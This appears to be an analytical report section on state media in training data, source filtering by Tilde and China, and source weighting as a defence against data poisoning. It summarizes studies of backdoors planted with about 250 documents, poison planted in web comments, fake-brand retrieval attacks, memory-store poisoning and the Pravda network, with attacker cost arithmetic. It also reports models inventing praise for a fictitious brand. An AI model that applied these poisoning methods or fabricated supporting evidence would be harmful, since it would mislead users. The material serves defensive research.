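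The new tests, unlike the old ones, leave out any question that a model refuses to answer in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports that this removed 33.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions in the comparison between countries. Messing reports that newer models complete far more of the state media phrases, but some of this increase may come from a change in method. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to four times as much.

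### State media in 114 languages

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how much state media appears in training text in other languages. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, or about 58 million after removing repeats. The articles come from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training corpora.

State media includes any outlet that a government owns, funds or heavily influences. The researchers used ratings from a database called State Media Monitor to separate outlets whose editors are independent, such as the BBC, from those the state controls, such as Russia's RT. Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent outlets fell from about 0.22% of all English pages to 0.01%. Controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of all English pages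 to 0.18%, and state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. The researchers attribute the sharp change in late 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers.

The shares are much larger in some smaller languages. The last column below is state media's share of all pages multiplied by the fraction of state media pages that come from controlled outlets.

| Language | State media as a share of web pages | Controlled outlets as a share of web pages |
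|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |

The Uyghur figure covers more than the Chinese government's outlets. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. These include Radio Free Asia, which has long published reports in Uyghur that criticize Beijing. A developer who excluded every controlled outlet would remove those reports along with Beijing's.

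Li, Haider and colleagues found that state media made up 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, compared with Waight and colleagues' 1.64%. The two studies used different corpora and definitions, but much of the gap probably comes from how they searched. Li, Haider and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues counted copied wording wherever it appeared. If other sites also copy state media text in Khmer or Uyghur, the figures in the table are too low.

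### Why small languages are more exposed

Cambodia's state outlets supplied about 82,000 pages in languages other than English, and China's supplied about 419,000. But state media makes up a far larger share of Khmer text than of Chinese text, because so many other people write in Chinese. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country.

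Source weights are also less useful in such a language, since lowering a source's weight has little effect when no other source covers the subject. If nearly every Turkmen page about the president comes from the state, the model could learn a different view only from text in other languages. The comparison between countries suggests that views carry over only partly between languages, since the same model gives different answers in different languages.

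Excluding all state media would remove 6.8% of Māori pages without protecting against propaganda, because all of the state media in Māori comes from independent public broadcasters. Excluding only state-controlled outlets would avoid this loss, but it would still remove nearly 6% of Khmer pages. Web text in small languages is often scarce and of poor quality, while a state newspaper at least contains edited sentences, place names and weather reports. A model trained without such text might write worse Khmer on every subject, but Li, Haider and colleagues did not test this by training models with and without state media.

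Governments are also the right source for some facts. Waight and colleagues ran a smaller test on vaccine schedules in over 59 countries and concluded that institutions other than state media can influence models in the same way. A parent who asks in the local language when to vaccinate a baby probably wants the schedule that local clinics follow. A developer could therefore keep a government's health advice and sports news and give less weight to its articles about national leaders.

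Another option is to include rival governments' media and hope that their biases cancel out, but this can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Li, Haider and colleagues tested a similar approach with retrieval, asking four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. On Crimea, for example, a Russian article reported that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one reported that Russia had annexed it. When models read articles from all the countries claiming a territory, their answers were more consistent across languages than when they read only one country's articles. But these answers also agreed least with the answer key, which came from Wikipedia.

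### How TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian propaganda

The Latvian company Tilde excluded some sources when it trained TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. In the first of two steps, it blocked websites by address, including Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian propaganda sites (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*).

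They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. So they used software to sort the text into 200 groups by vocabulary, and removed the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This took out about 5% of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues filtered Russian text by topic mainly because Russian law punishes people for publishing opposing views. Since March 2022, Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and later rules restrict favourable statements about LGBT people. Russian web text on these subjects is therefore likely to give one view even where Russians disagree. They did not filter other languages by topic, because people writing in them can usually express competing views.

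This is a good argument for distrusting agreement among Russian websites, because jury theorems assume that sources judge independently, and fear of prison influences them all. It is a weaker argument for removing whole subjects, because a filter that selects by topic would remove not only propaganda but also what exiled Russian journalists write about the war and what gay Russians write about their own lives. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

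TildeOpen's developers did not measure whether the filter worked. They ran no test for political bias, partly because suitable tests do not exist in most of the model's languages, and they could not afford to train a second model without the filter for comparison. They warn that TildeOpen may still repeat Russian propaganda. A cheaper check would be to train two small models, one on the filtered Russian text and one on the unfiltered text, and compare how they answer Waight and colleagues' questions in Russian and English. The researchers could also ask both models factual questions about Russian history, to find out what knowledge the model loses because of the filter.

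### China's rules on training sources

In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document. It requires developers to assess a source of training data before collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since succeeded it and appears to keep the same limit. This limit applies to each source, so it is not comparable with the 5% of Russian documents that Tilde removed.

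The forbidden content includes pornography and incitement to violence, which developers elsewhere also try to remove, but it also includes text that officials consider a threat to the political system or national unity. A news site would fail if 6% of its articles were accurate reports on protests that the government has banned people from discussing. A party newspaper that exaggerated the harvest in 6% of its articles would presumably pass, because officials would hardly classify the government's own figures as illegal.

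Both filters remove political text without checking whether each claim is false, and both rely partly on governments. Bergmanis and colleagues describe blocking the sanctioned sites as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. The EU rules they cite prohibit broadcasting and distributing those outlets' content, but it is less clear that they prohibit training a model on it.

Tilde wanted to stop one government's censorship from determining what its model learned about the war, whereas China's rules extend state censorship to language models, which makes models less likely to learn anything that contradicts the official press.

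The two differ less in openness, because China publishes its standard and Tilde has published its method. An outsider would also need Tilde's custom blocklists and the list of groups it removed to repeat its filtering exactly. Checking a Chinese developer's filtering would require knowing which sources it had rejected and why.

The biggest practical difference is how people can challenge the decisions. RT France challenged the EU's ban in court, although it lost in July 2022. No law required Tilde to remove Russian text about history or LGBT people, so another European developer can keep that text and publish a rival model. In China, regulators assess chatbots before companies can offer them to the public, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. A Chinese developer who believed a banned account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings was accurate would have no realistic way to win the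 right to train a public chatbot on it.

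## Does source weighting stop data poisoning or reward imitation of authority?

The Pravda network, which Tilde blocked when it trained TildeOpen, publishes so much and attracts so few readers that some researchers think its real audience is AI crawlers. If they are right, the network is attempting data poisoning, the placing of text where developers will collect it for training, in order to change a model's behaviour or beliefs. Source weighting looks like a natural defence because it reduces the influence of sites that anyone can set up, but it also rewards authority imitation, which is giving unreliable text the marks of a trusted source.

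### What it costs to outweigh the truth

Suppose 100 web pages correctly report that a painkiller slightly raises the risk of a heart condition. Ten are on trusted medical sites and 90 are on ordinary ones. A rival manufacturer wants language models to answer that the painkiller doubles the risk, and it succeeds if the pages making that claim have more total weight in training than the accurate pages.

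Suppose 10 trusted pages and 90 ordinary pages state a true claim, and an attacker publishes pages that contradict it. If every page counts equally, the attacker needs 101 pages to outweigh the true claim. If the developer gives each trusted page a weight of 20 and each ordinary page a weight of 1, the true claim has a total weight of 10 × 20 + 90 × 1 = 290. The attacker then needs 291 ordinary pages, or 15 pages that pass as trusted, which have a total weight of 300.

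How source weighting affects an attacker's costs depends on how hard it is to make a page pass as trusted. The table measures costs in ordinary pages, so a price of 5 means that a page that passes as trusted costs as much as five ordinary ones.

| Price of a page that passes as trusted | Cheapest attack without weights | Cheapest attack with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 15 |
| 5 | 101 | 75 |
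| 10 | 101 | 150 |
| 20 or more | 101 | 291 |

Weighting raises the attacker's costs only if a page that passes as trusted costs more than about 6.7 times (101/15) as much as an ordinary one. At best it nearly triples them, and at worst it cuts them by 85%.

The more weight trusted pages get, the more it matters whether an attacker can pass as trusted. If trusted pages had a weight of 100, an attacker would need 1,091 ordinary pages but only 11 that pass as trusted. Weighting would then help only if each page that passes as trusted cost more than about 9.2 times as much as an ordinary page.

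### When 250 documents are enough

The example assumes that an attacker has to outweigh other text, which is not always true. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Here, the phrase made the model produce gibberish.

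The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet they worked about equally well in both. The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the training data for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for backdoors planted during later training. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

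One likely reason the share mattered so little is that the trigger phrase appeared almost nowhere else in the training text. A false claim about a well-known drug, by contrast, has to compete with everything else written about it. Souly and colleagues did not test false claims, so we can't conclude that 250 documents would change a model's beliefs about the painkiller. The result is more worrying for subjects that few people write about, such as a new product or a minor official.

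Source weights might still help against a backdoor. If a developer trained on only one in twenty pages from unknown sites, an attacker would need to publish about 5,000 documents to get 250 into the training data. But if the developer repeated high-scoring pages several times, as Dolma 3's developers do, an attacker whose pages scored well would presumably need fewer. Souly and colleagues added their documents directly, so their experiments do not test either possibility.

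### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker may not need to build a trusted page if a trusted site lets visitors post on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments planted under web pages would end up in a training corpus. They replaced comments in saved copies of pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the copies through the filters used for Dolma 3.

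They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. When software converted those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained them passed the filters. Multiplying these gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

so about 0.13% of crawled documents could carry a planted comment into the corpus. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, or about half as much. The comparison is a little misleading, because an attacker would have to comment on every available page to reach 0.13%. The estimate may also be too high, since some sites have defences against automated comments that the researchers could not see in saved pages.

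To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch with planted text that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. These are the results for the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters:

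| Planted share of training tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. This is encouraging, because commercial models are much larger and go through more post-training. But Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors planted during pretraining survived later training, so developers can't rely on instruction tuning to remove every kind of poison.

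For the largest model, even the lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens, or very roughly 10,000 short comments. If one attempt in 750 succeeded, as the 0.13% estimate implies, an attacker would need to try more than 7 million pages to place that many. Smaller doses might also work, but the researchers did not test them.

Source weighting can give a page's rating to text that the page's owner did not write. Dolma 3's classifier gives one score to a whole document, including the comments. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. If a developer gave hospital websites a weight of 20, a stranger's comment on a hospital's blog would get that weight too. In the painkiller example, the attacker could then pass as trusted for no more than the cost of commenting on an ordinary page, and their costs would fall from 101 to 15.

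A developer could avoid this by removing comments before scoring a page, or by giving them a separate, lower weight. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different dates to find text visitors have added since the last crawl.

### Poison that reads well

Quality filters stop some attacks. In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), researchers planted text in a dataset so that its owner could later find out whether somebody had trained a model on it. The planted text was mostly strings of unrelated words, which the researchers had not tried to disguise. The quality classifier they tested rated every sample as low quality, so a developer who filtered with it would have removed them all. Souly and colleagues' documents also contained long stretches of gibberish, so a filter might have caught many of those.

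A filter that scores wording has much less evidence to use when the poison is a fluent false sentence. Graf and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rewrites web text before another model trains on it. Rewriting removed the cruder attacks, such as those meant to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

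### Trust scores in retrieval

Researchers have tested trust scores more often in retrieval than in training, and results from one don't automatically apply to the other. A planted page can affect a retrieval system's answers as soon as a search engine finds it, but the effect ends when the page disappears from the results. Poisoned training text takes longer to affect users, and a developer may have to retrain the model to remove its influence.

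Fake reviews are already a business. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a Chinese state television programme exposed companies that posted them online to get invented brands into AI assistants' recommendations, sometimes within hours.

Luo and Chen simulated such attacks on saved search results for 225 products, replacing a real brand with an invented one in the top three pages. The 12 models they tested recommended the invented brand between 13.3% and 73.8% of the time. On average, the models recommended it in 81.7% of searches for places to eat but only 22.8% of searches for phones and computers. They recommended it less often in categories where they already tended to recommend the same real brands, so knowledge from training seems to protect them.

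The researchers then ordered the ten retrieved pages by who controlled publication, with licensed media and brands' own websites first, shops next, and pages that anyone could write last. This cut the rate of fake recommendations across six open models from 50.4% to 42.1%, a drop of about one-sixth.

The test may understate how well this defence would work against real attackers, who mostly post on sites open to anyone. The researchers altered the top three pages regardless of the kind of site, and only about a third of those pages were clearly user-written. Moving user-written pages to the bottom could not help when the invented brand was on a magazine's page.

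Other defences had worse side effects. Rejecting brands mentioned on fewer than four of the ten pages caught 90% of the fakes but also discarded 63% of the legitimate recommendations. Telling models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands made them recommend the invented brand more often, by 10.5 percentage points on average.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) explains why it is hard to choose the right weight for trust. The study tested the author's own product, a memory store for AI agents. Adding 360 false statements, about 1.2% of the store, cut an agent's accuracy on 120 questions from 85% to 30%. Software that screens new memories for hidden instructions rejected none of the statements, because they were ordinary sentences apart from being false.

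The product also ranks memories by a score that, leaving out some smaller terms, is

score = *a* × similarity + *b* × trust

where similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. Trust is 0 for text from an untrusted channel, such as a web page, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. At the product's original settings, *a* was 0.60 and *b* was 0.15, so a trusted memory's advantage was 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. An untrusted memory could overcome this by being 0.105/0.60 = 0.175 more similar to the question. The false statements used the wording of the questions and were 0.32 more similar than the true ones, so the trust score made no measurable difference.

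Changing *a* to 0.45 and *b* to 0.35 raised accuracy from 30% to 47.5%. But an untrusted memory now had to be 0.54 more similar than a trusted one to outrank it, and almost none could be. In another test, Karunanidhi removed the false statements and marked the memories containing the correct answers as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because none of those memories ranked high enough for the agent to read them.

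That test is an extreme case, since real systems would seldom get every correct answer from an untrusted channel. It is still a good warning that high weights can suppress the fisher's true report that a waterway has silted up as easily as a lie. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved memories can come from untrusted channels instead of lowering their scores, but has not built or tested this.

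Trust scores also depend on honest labels. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran a small test with 120 health documents and ten questions. They multiplied each document's similarity score by a weight for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text. This reduced the share of deliberately misleading documents among the top five results only from 32% to 28%. Misleading documents were harder to suppress when they were falsely labeled as a more trusted type of source.

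### How much influence does the Pravda network have?

VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 as a system of more than 190 websites in many languages. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to investigations that Bergmanis and colleagues cite. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network copies its articles from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A developer should therefore treat the articles as copies.

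One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named the suspected strategy "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they write only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

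Studies have reached conflicting results about the network's influence. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots, when asked about 15 false stories, repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. The chatbots cited one of the network's sites in 34 answers (8%), and four of those used it to support a false claim.

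The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, for not publishing them all, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that identified it as disinformation. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells to AI companies. But Alyukov and colleagues' study was small, used only English, and included some claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Both studies tested chatbots that are now old.

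Alyukov and colleagues found that almost all the citations came in answers to very specific questions about stories that reputable outlets had not covered, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. They attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects with little reliable information, rather than to manipulation. But both explanations can be true, because a propagandist who invents a detailed story also creates a subject that nobody else has written about. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately.

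Neither study establishes that the network has changed what any model learned in training. Chatbots that search the web can cite a site they never trained on. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard itself describing the network's strategy as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data".

Blocking the network's known addresses, as Tilde did, is still a sensible precaution that takes little effort, but it does not remove the network's claims from other sites. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst found that Wikipedia articles and Community Notes, the notes that users of X add to misleading posts, often cited the network (DFRLab, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). If a Wikipedia article repeats a claim from one of these sites, a developer who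 trusts Wikipedia will give the claim the same weight as the rest of Wikipedia. To avoid this, the developer would need to trace the claim back to its origin.

### Which marks of authority are hard to copy?

Source weights protect a model best when they depend on marks that an attacker would struggle to copy.

| Mark of authority | What an attacker needs to copy it | How it can mislead even when genuine |
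|---|---|---|
| Formal tone and correct spelling | A language model | Careless outlets write this way too |
| Professional layout and a corrections page | A website template | An outlet can look professional and still be wrong |
| Claimed credentials | A line of text, unless somebody checks it | Experts make mistakes, especially outside their field |
| A long record of accuracy | Years of accurate publishing, or enough money to buy a site with such a record | The owner or the staff can change |
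| Verified origin | Access to the publisher's systems | It establishes who published a claim, not whether the claim is true |
| Independent corroboration | Control of several sources with no visible connection | Separate sources can rely on the same bad evidence |

Anyone with a language model can now write in the tone of a medical journal for about the price of a blog post. That is far short of the 6.7-fold difference in cost that the painkiller example requires, so weighting text by its tone would make the attack cheaper. Claiming credentials costs just as little if nobody checks them.

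Models can add marks of authority themselves. When Luo and Chen's altered pages fooled a model, it often invented evidence that other people liked the product. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended a fictitious brand of screen protector with praise that did not appear in the altered pages, such as claims that it was popular in technical communities.

A long record is much harder to copy, because the attacker has to publish accurate information for years before gaining anything from a lie. Publishers can prove that an article is theirs with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. This would stop a stranger from passing off an article as a medical journal's. If the signature covers only the article, it would also prevent comments on the article from receiving the journal's rating.

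An attacker can cheaply fake corroboration by setting up fifteen sites that cite each other. But if the developer required the fifteen trusted pages in the painkiller example to come from publishers with different owners, staff and evidence, the attacker would have to build or buy fifteen separate reputations.

Signs of reliability that are hard for attackers to acquire are often also hard for honest newcomers, such as the fisher who posts once about the silted channel. This is another reason to give newcomers' posts a low weight rather than exclude them.

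### When an attacker captures a trusted source

An attacker who controls a trusted source does not need to imitate one. In the painkiller example, each trusted page the attacker changes moves a weight of 20 from the true claim to the false one. An attacker who changed eight of the ten trusted pages would win, because the false claim would have a weight of 160 and the true claim only 130. Without weights, an attacker who changed all ten would still lose by 90 pages to 10.

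*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that attackers routinely buy lapsed web addresses to exploit the "residual trust" attached to them. A developer with an old reliability list could then give the new owner's text the weight that the previous owner had earned. The paper also shows that a temporary false edit to Wikipedia can enter a dataset if the site's official copy captures it before editors remove it.

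Better provenance would help in both cases. A rating could cover only text published while a particular owner controlled the address. For sites that anyone can edit, developers could use only text that has survived for some weeks, although this would also delay genuine corrections.

Capture is harder to detect when the owner stays the same, for example if someone hacks a newspaper or threatens its editor. The attacker can leave every other article accurate, so checking the newspaper's record won't reveal the attack. The false claim may also affect the model unusually strongly, as errors from a usually reliable source did in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with random tags.

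The risk that an attacker has captured a source limits how much weight any single source deserves. Suppose a newspaper is right 99.9% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 999. If there is also a 1% chance that an attacker controls the newspaper and would print this claim whether or not it was true, the multiplier falls to about 91. Even for a newspaper with a perfect record, the multiplier could not exceed 100, or 10 if the chance of capture were 10%.

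Attackers are more likely to target claims that are worth money or power, so the limit should be lower for an article about a drug's safety than for last night's football results. Adding a second newspaper can provide much more evidence than giving the first a higher weight. If each has a 1% chance of being captured by an attacker, their agreement could multiply the odds that a claim is true by up to 10,000, as long as no attacker could reach both by corrupting a news agency whose reports they both print.

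## Who should set the weights, and how could others check them?

Six candidates could decide how much weight each source gets: the developer, a commercial rater, an open community of editors, the state, the user, or an algorithm that scores sources by their records. The table compares them on four tests: whether their weights would make answers more accurate, how hard it would be for an interested party to gain control of the weights, whether people who disagree can get a weight changed, and whether the method would work in many countries and languages.

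| Who sets the weights | Accuracy | Resistance to capture | Openness to challenge | Many countries and languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can test weights by training models | Weak, because owners, business partners and governments can all press for changes | Weak unless the developer publishes the weights | Wide reach, but little local knowledge |
| Commercial rater | Good at spotting habitual fabricators, less direct for other outlets | Depends on customers, who may leave under pressure | Outlets can complain and customers can switch | Good only where the company has local analysts |
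| Open community | Good for sources that editors often discuss | Organized groups can join, but others can see what they do | Strong | Depends on the number of editors in each language |
| State | Good for some official facts, poor for claims about the state itself | Weak, because officials are an interested party | Fair where courts are independent, almost none elsewhere | Each state would want its own weights |
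| User | Depends on the user | Fairly strong, unless most people keep the default settings | Users can change only their own weights | Strong in principle |
| Algorithm | Good where many independent sources make checkable claims | Attackers can build up false records | Strong if the code and data are public | Weak where there are few sources |

If accuracy is the goal, the developer has the best claim to set the weights, because it can test how different weights affect its own models. But a developer that pays a newspaper group for its archive may want to give that group's articles more weight, and a government that buys the developer's models may want different weights. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain in their introductory guide, *Language Models*, that companies very often treat their training data as a trade secret. Outsiders would therefore have trouble finding out which of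 these motives had affected the weights.

A commercial rater does not sell language models, and its analysts read the sites they rate and ask editors for comment, which few developers would do for thousands of outlets. However, NewsGuard's dispute with the FTC shows that a government can pressure the customers of a rater it dislikes.

Anyone who thinks Wikipedia's editors have misjudged a newspaper can read their reasons and reply. None of the other candidates is as easy to challenge. But people with the most time to argue have the most influence, and they may not be typical readers. A Wikipedia in a small language may have so few active editors that a determined group could outnumber them.

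The best argument for letting the state set the weights is that voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, whereas nobody elected the developer or the rating company. But ministers would then decide how much a model should rely on newspapers that investigate them. Under China's rules, developers must reject sources for publishing accurate reports on forbidden subjects. A state could instead require developers to disclose the weights they give sources, without setting them itself.

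An algorithm can apply the same rule to a ministry and to a fisher's forum posts, and it can process more text than any group of people could read. If its owner publishes the code and data, anyone can repeat the calculation. The main objection is that somebody still has to choose which claims count towards a source's record. A test on share prices would favour the financial press, while one on village history would favour parish newsletters. Truth-discovery algorithms can work without a set of known answers, but then they may rate sources as more reliable because they make the same mistake.

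### Should users choose their own weights?

Serrano and colleagues argue that what counts as "better" training data is a subjective question of values and norms. They hope researchers will find ways to fit a model's data to different communities and uses, instead of assuming that quality means the same thing everywhere or that one large model will be best for everyone. They are right that the best data depends on its purpose. A pharmacist needs drug trials, while a historian of Soviet propaganda needs a great deal of *Pravda*.

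Some communities already adapt models for themselves. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe Bielik, a model from the open collaboration SpeakLeash. Its training data focused on Polish and EU law and administration, and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. But few communities can afford to pretrain a large model from scratch. Bielik is a modified version of a model from the French company Mistral, so it presumably still reflects much of Mistral's choice of sources.

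The argument from purpose is convincing for subjects, languages and styles, but much less so for facts. Whether the painkiller raises the risk of a heart condition doesn't depend on who is asking. People who choose their own weights may also favor sources that confirm what they already believe.

Suppose a man is 80% sure that a painkiller is dangerous. He finds a website that warns against every drug, and weights it as if it were right 90% of the time. When the site warns against the painkiller, his odds rise from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1, and he becomes 97% sure. He should have stayed at 80%, because the site would have published the same warning about a harmless drug. A model that used his weights would make the same mistake, and he might mistake its answer for independent evidence.

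Asking a language model to choose the weights might not help, since the models Yang and Menczer tested would give outlets partisan ratings if told to.

A developer could reduce this risk by letting users choose weights for retrieval, where changes take little compute and are easy to reverse, and by also showing them the answer under the default weights. If the default answer gives the danger a probability of 20%, the man would at least learn that his answer depends on which sources he picked, even if he then chose to ignore the default.

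### What should a rating describe?

Whoever sets the weights has to decide whether to rate whole outlets, subjects or individual claims. Suppose 80% of a newspaper's claims are about sport and 20% are about health. Its sport claims are right 98% of the time and its health claims only 58% of the time, so it is right 90% of the time overall. Under Bayes' rule, a developer using the overall figure would multiply the odds that a health claim is true by 9, when the correct multiplier is about 1.4.

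Rating outlets by subject costs more because it requires more checks. To estimate an accuracy of around 90% to within 5 percentage points, a rater needs to check about 140 randomly chosen claims. That comes to 1.4 million checks for 10,000 outlets, or 28 million if the rater scores each outlet separately on 20 subjects. Raters could save money by scoring each outlet only on subjects it often covers, and they could start with the subjects where mistakes do the most harm.

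Nobody can check every claim in a corpus of billions of pages, so developers would have to weight sources rather than individual claims. But raters could publish the claims they do check, with their verdicts. An outlet could then dispute a particular verdict, which is easier than arguing about a score of 69.5 out of 100.

Raters should also record provenance separately from their judgement of it, because people who disagree about an outlet's reliability can often agree on who owns it. The US government's funding of Radio Free Asia is a matter of record, but whether it controls the outlet is a judgement, and State Media Monitor changed its judgement in 2025. A developer that stores only the label "controlled" has to investigate again whenever someone overturns that judgement. Storing the owner, the date and any earlier page with the same wording would let the developer apply a new judgement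 to the existing records and share them with critics who want to try different weights.

Developers can delete disputed text or keep it with a label that identifies the publisher and the dispute. Keeping the painkiller blogs would make it easier to restore their influence if the blogger turned out to be right. But the models in Mayne and colleagues' experiments learned false claims as true despite warnings, so a cautious developer would also give the labelled text a low weight.

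### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Raters with the same politics may make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be weak evidence. One way to address this is to give credit only for agreement between people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes a simple version in which each statement's score is its level of support in the group that supports it least. A statement with 95% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 20%, so it ranks below a statement with 60% support in both.

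That rule requires knowing who belongs to which group. Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add corrections and context to posts, works this out from people's ratings. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title, describes the basic algorithm:

1. Contributors write notes about posts and rate each other's notes for helpfulness.
2. Software places every rater and every note on a scale, using only the pattern of ratings. The two ends of the scale often correspond to the political left and right, but nobody tells the software anyone's politics.
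3. The software predicts each rating with the formula below, and adjusts the numbers in it until the predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings.
4. X shows a note publicly if its own helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, is at least 0.40. A note that scores −0.08 or less counts as unhelpful, and anything in between needs more ratings.

The formula is

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

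where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoint. The positions of the rater and the note on the scale are *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, so the formula expects people to like notes from their own side.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all the raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and each rater is at either +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 find a note helpful, which counts as 1, and ten raters at −1 find it unhelpful, which counts as 0. The note's average rating is 0.9, but the formula fits these ratings exactly if *i*ₙ is 0.2 and *f*ₙ is 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. That *i*ₙ is too low for X to show the note. Another note, which 80% of the raters on each side find helpful, has a lower average of 0.8, but its *i*ₙ is 0.5, so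 X would show it.

This example leaves out the software's penalty on large values. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty is 0.15 for *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ but only 0.03 for positions on the scale, so the software attributes a rating to viewpoint whenever it can. If only the ninety raters at +1 had rated the first note, *i*ₙ would have been at most about 0.12, even if all of them had liked it.

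The notes that X publishes seem to be accurate, at least on medicine. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Coverage is much worse. The same year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticized X, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. Of these, 209 (74%) had no note visible to all users. The group chose the posts itself, so the figure may be different for other posts, but a strict requirement for agreement would probably leave many correct notes unpublished.

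The formula does not measure whether a note is true. A note repeating a flattering story about a country's history could pass if both sides believe the story, and a correct note could fail because one side hates it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X uses a single scale to avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the ratings for real ones. In a country divided by religion and language as well as by party, people at opposite ends of that scale might still share a prejudice.

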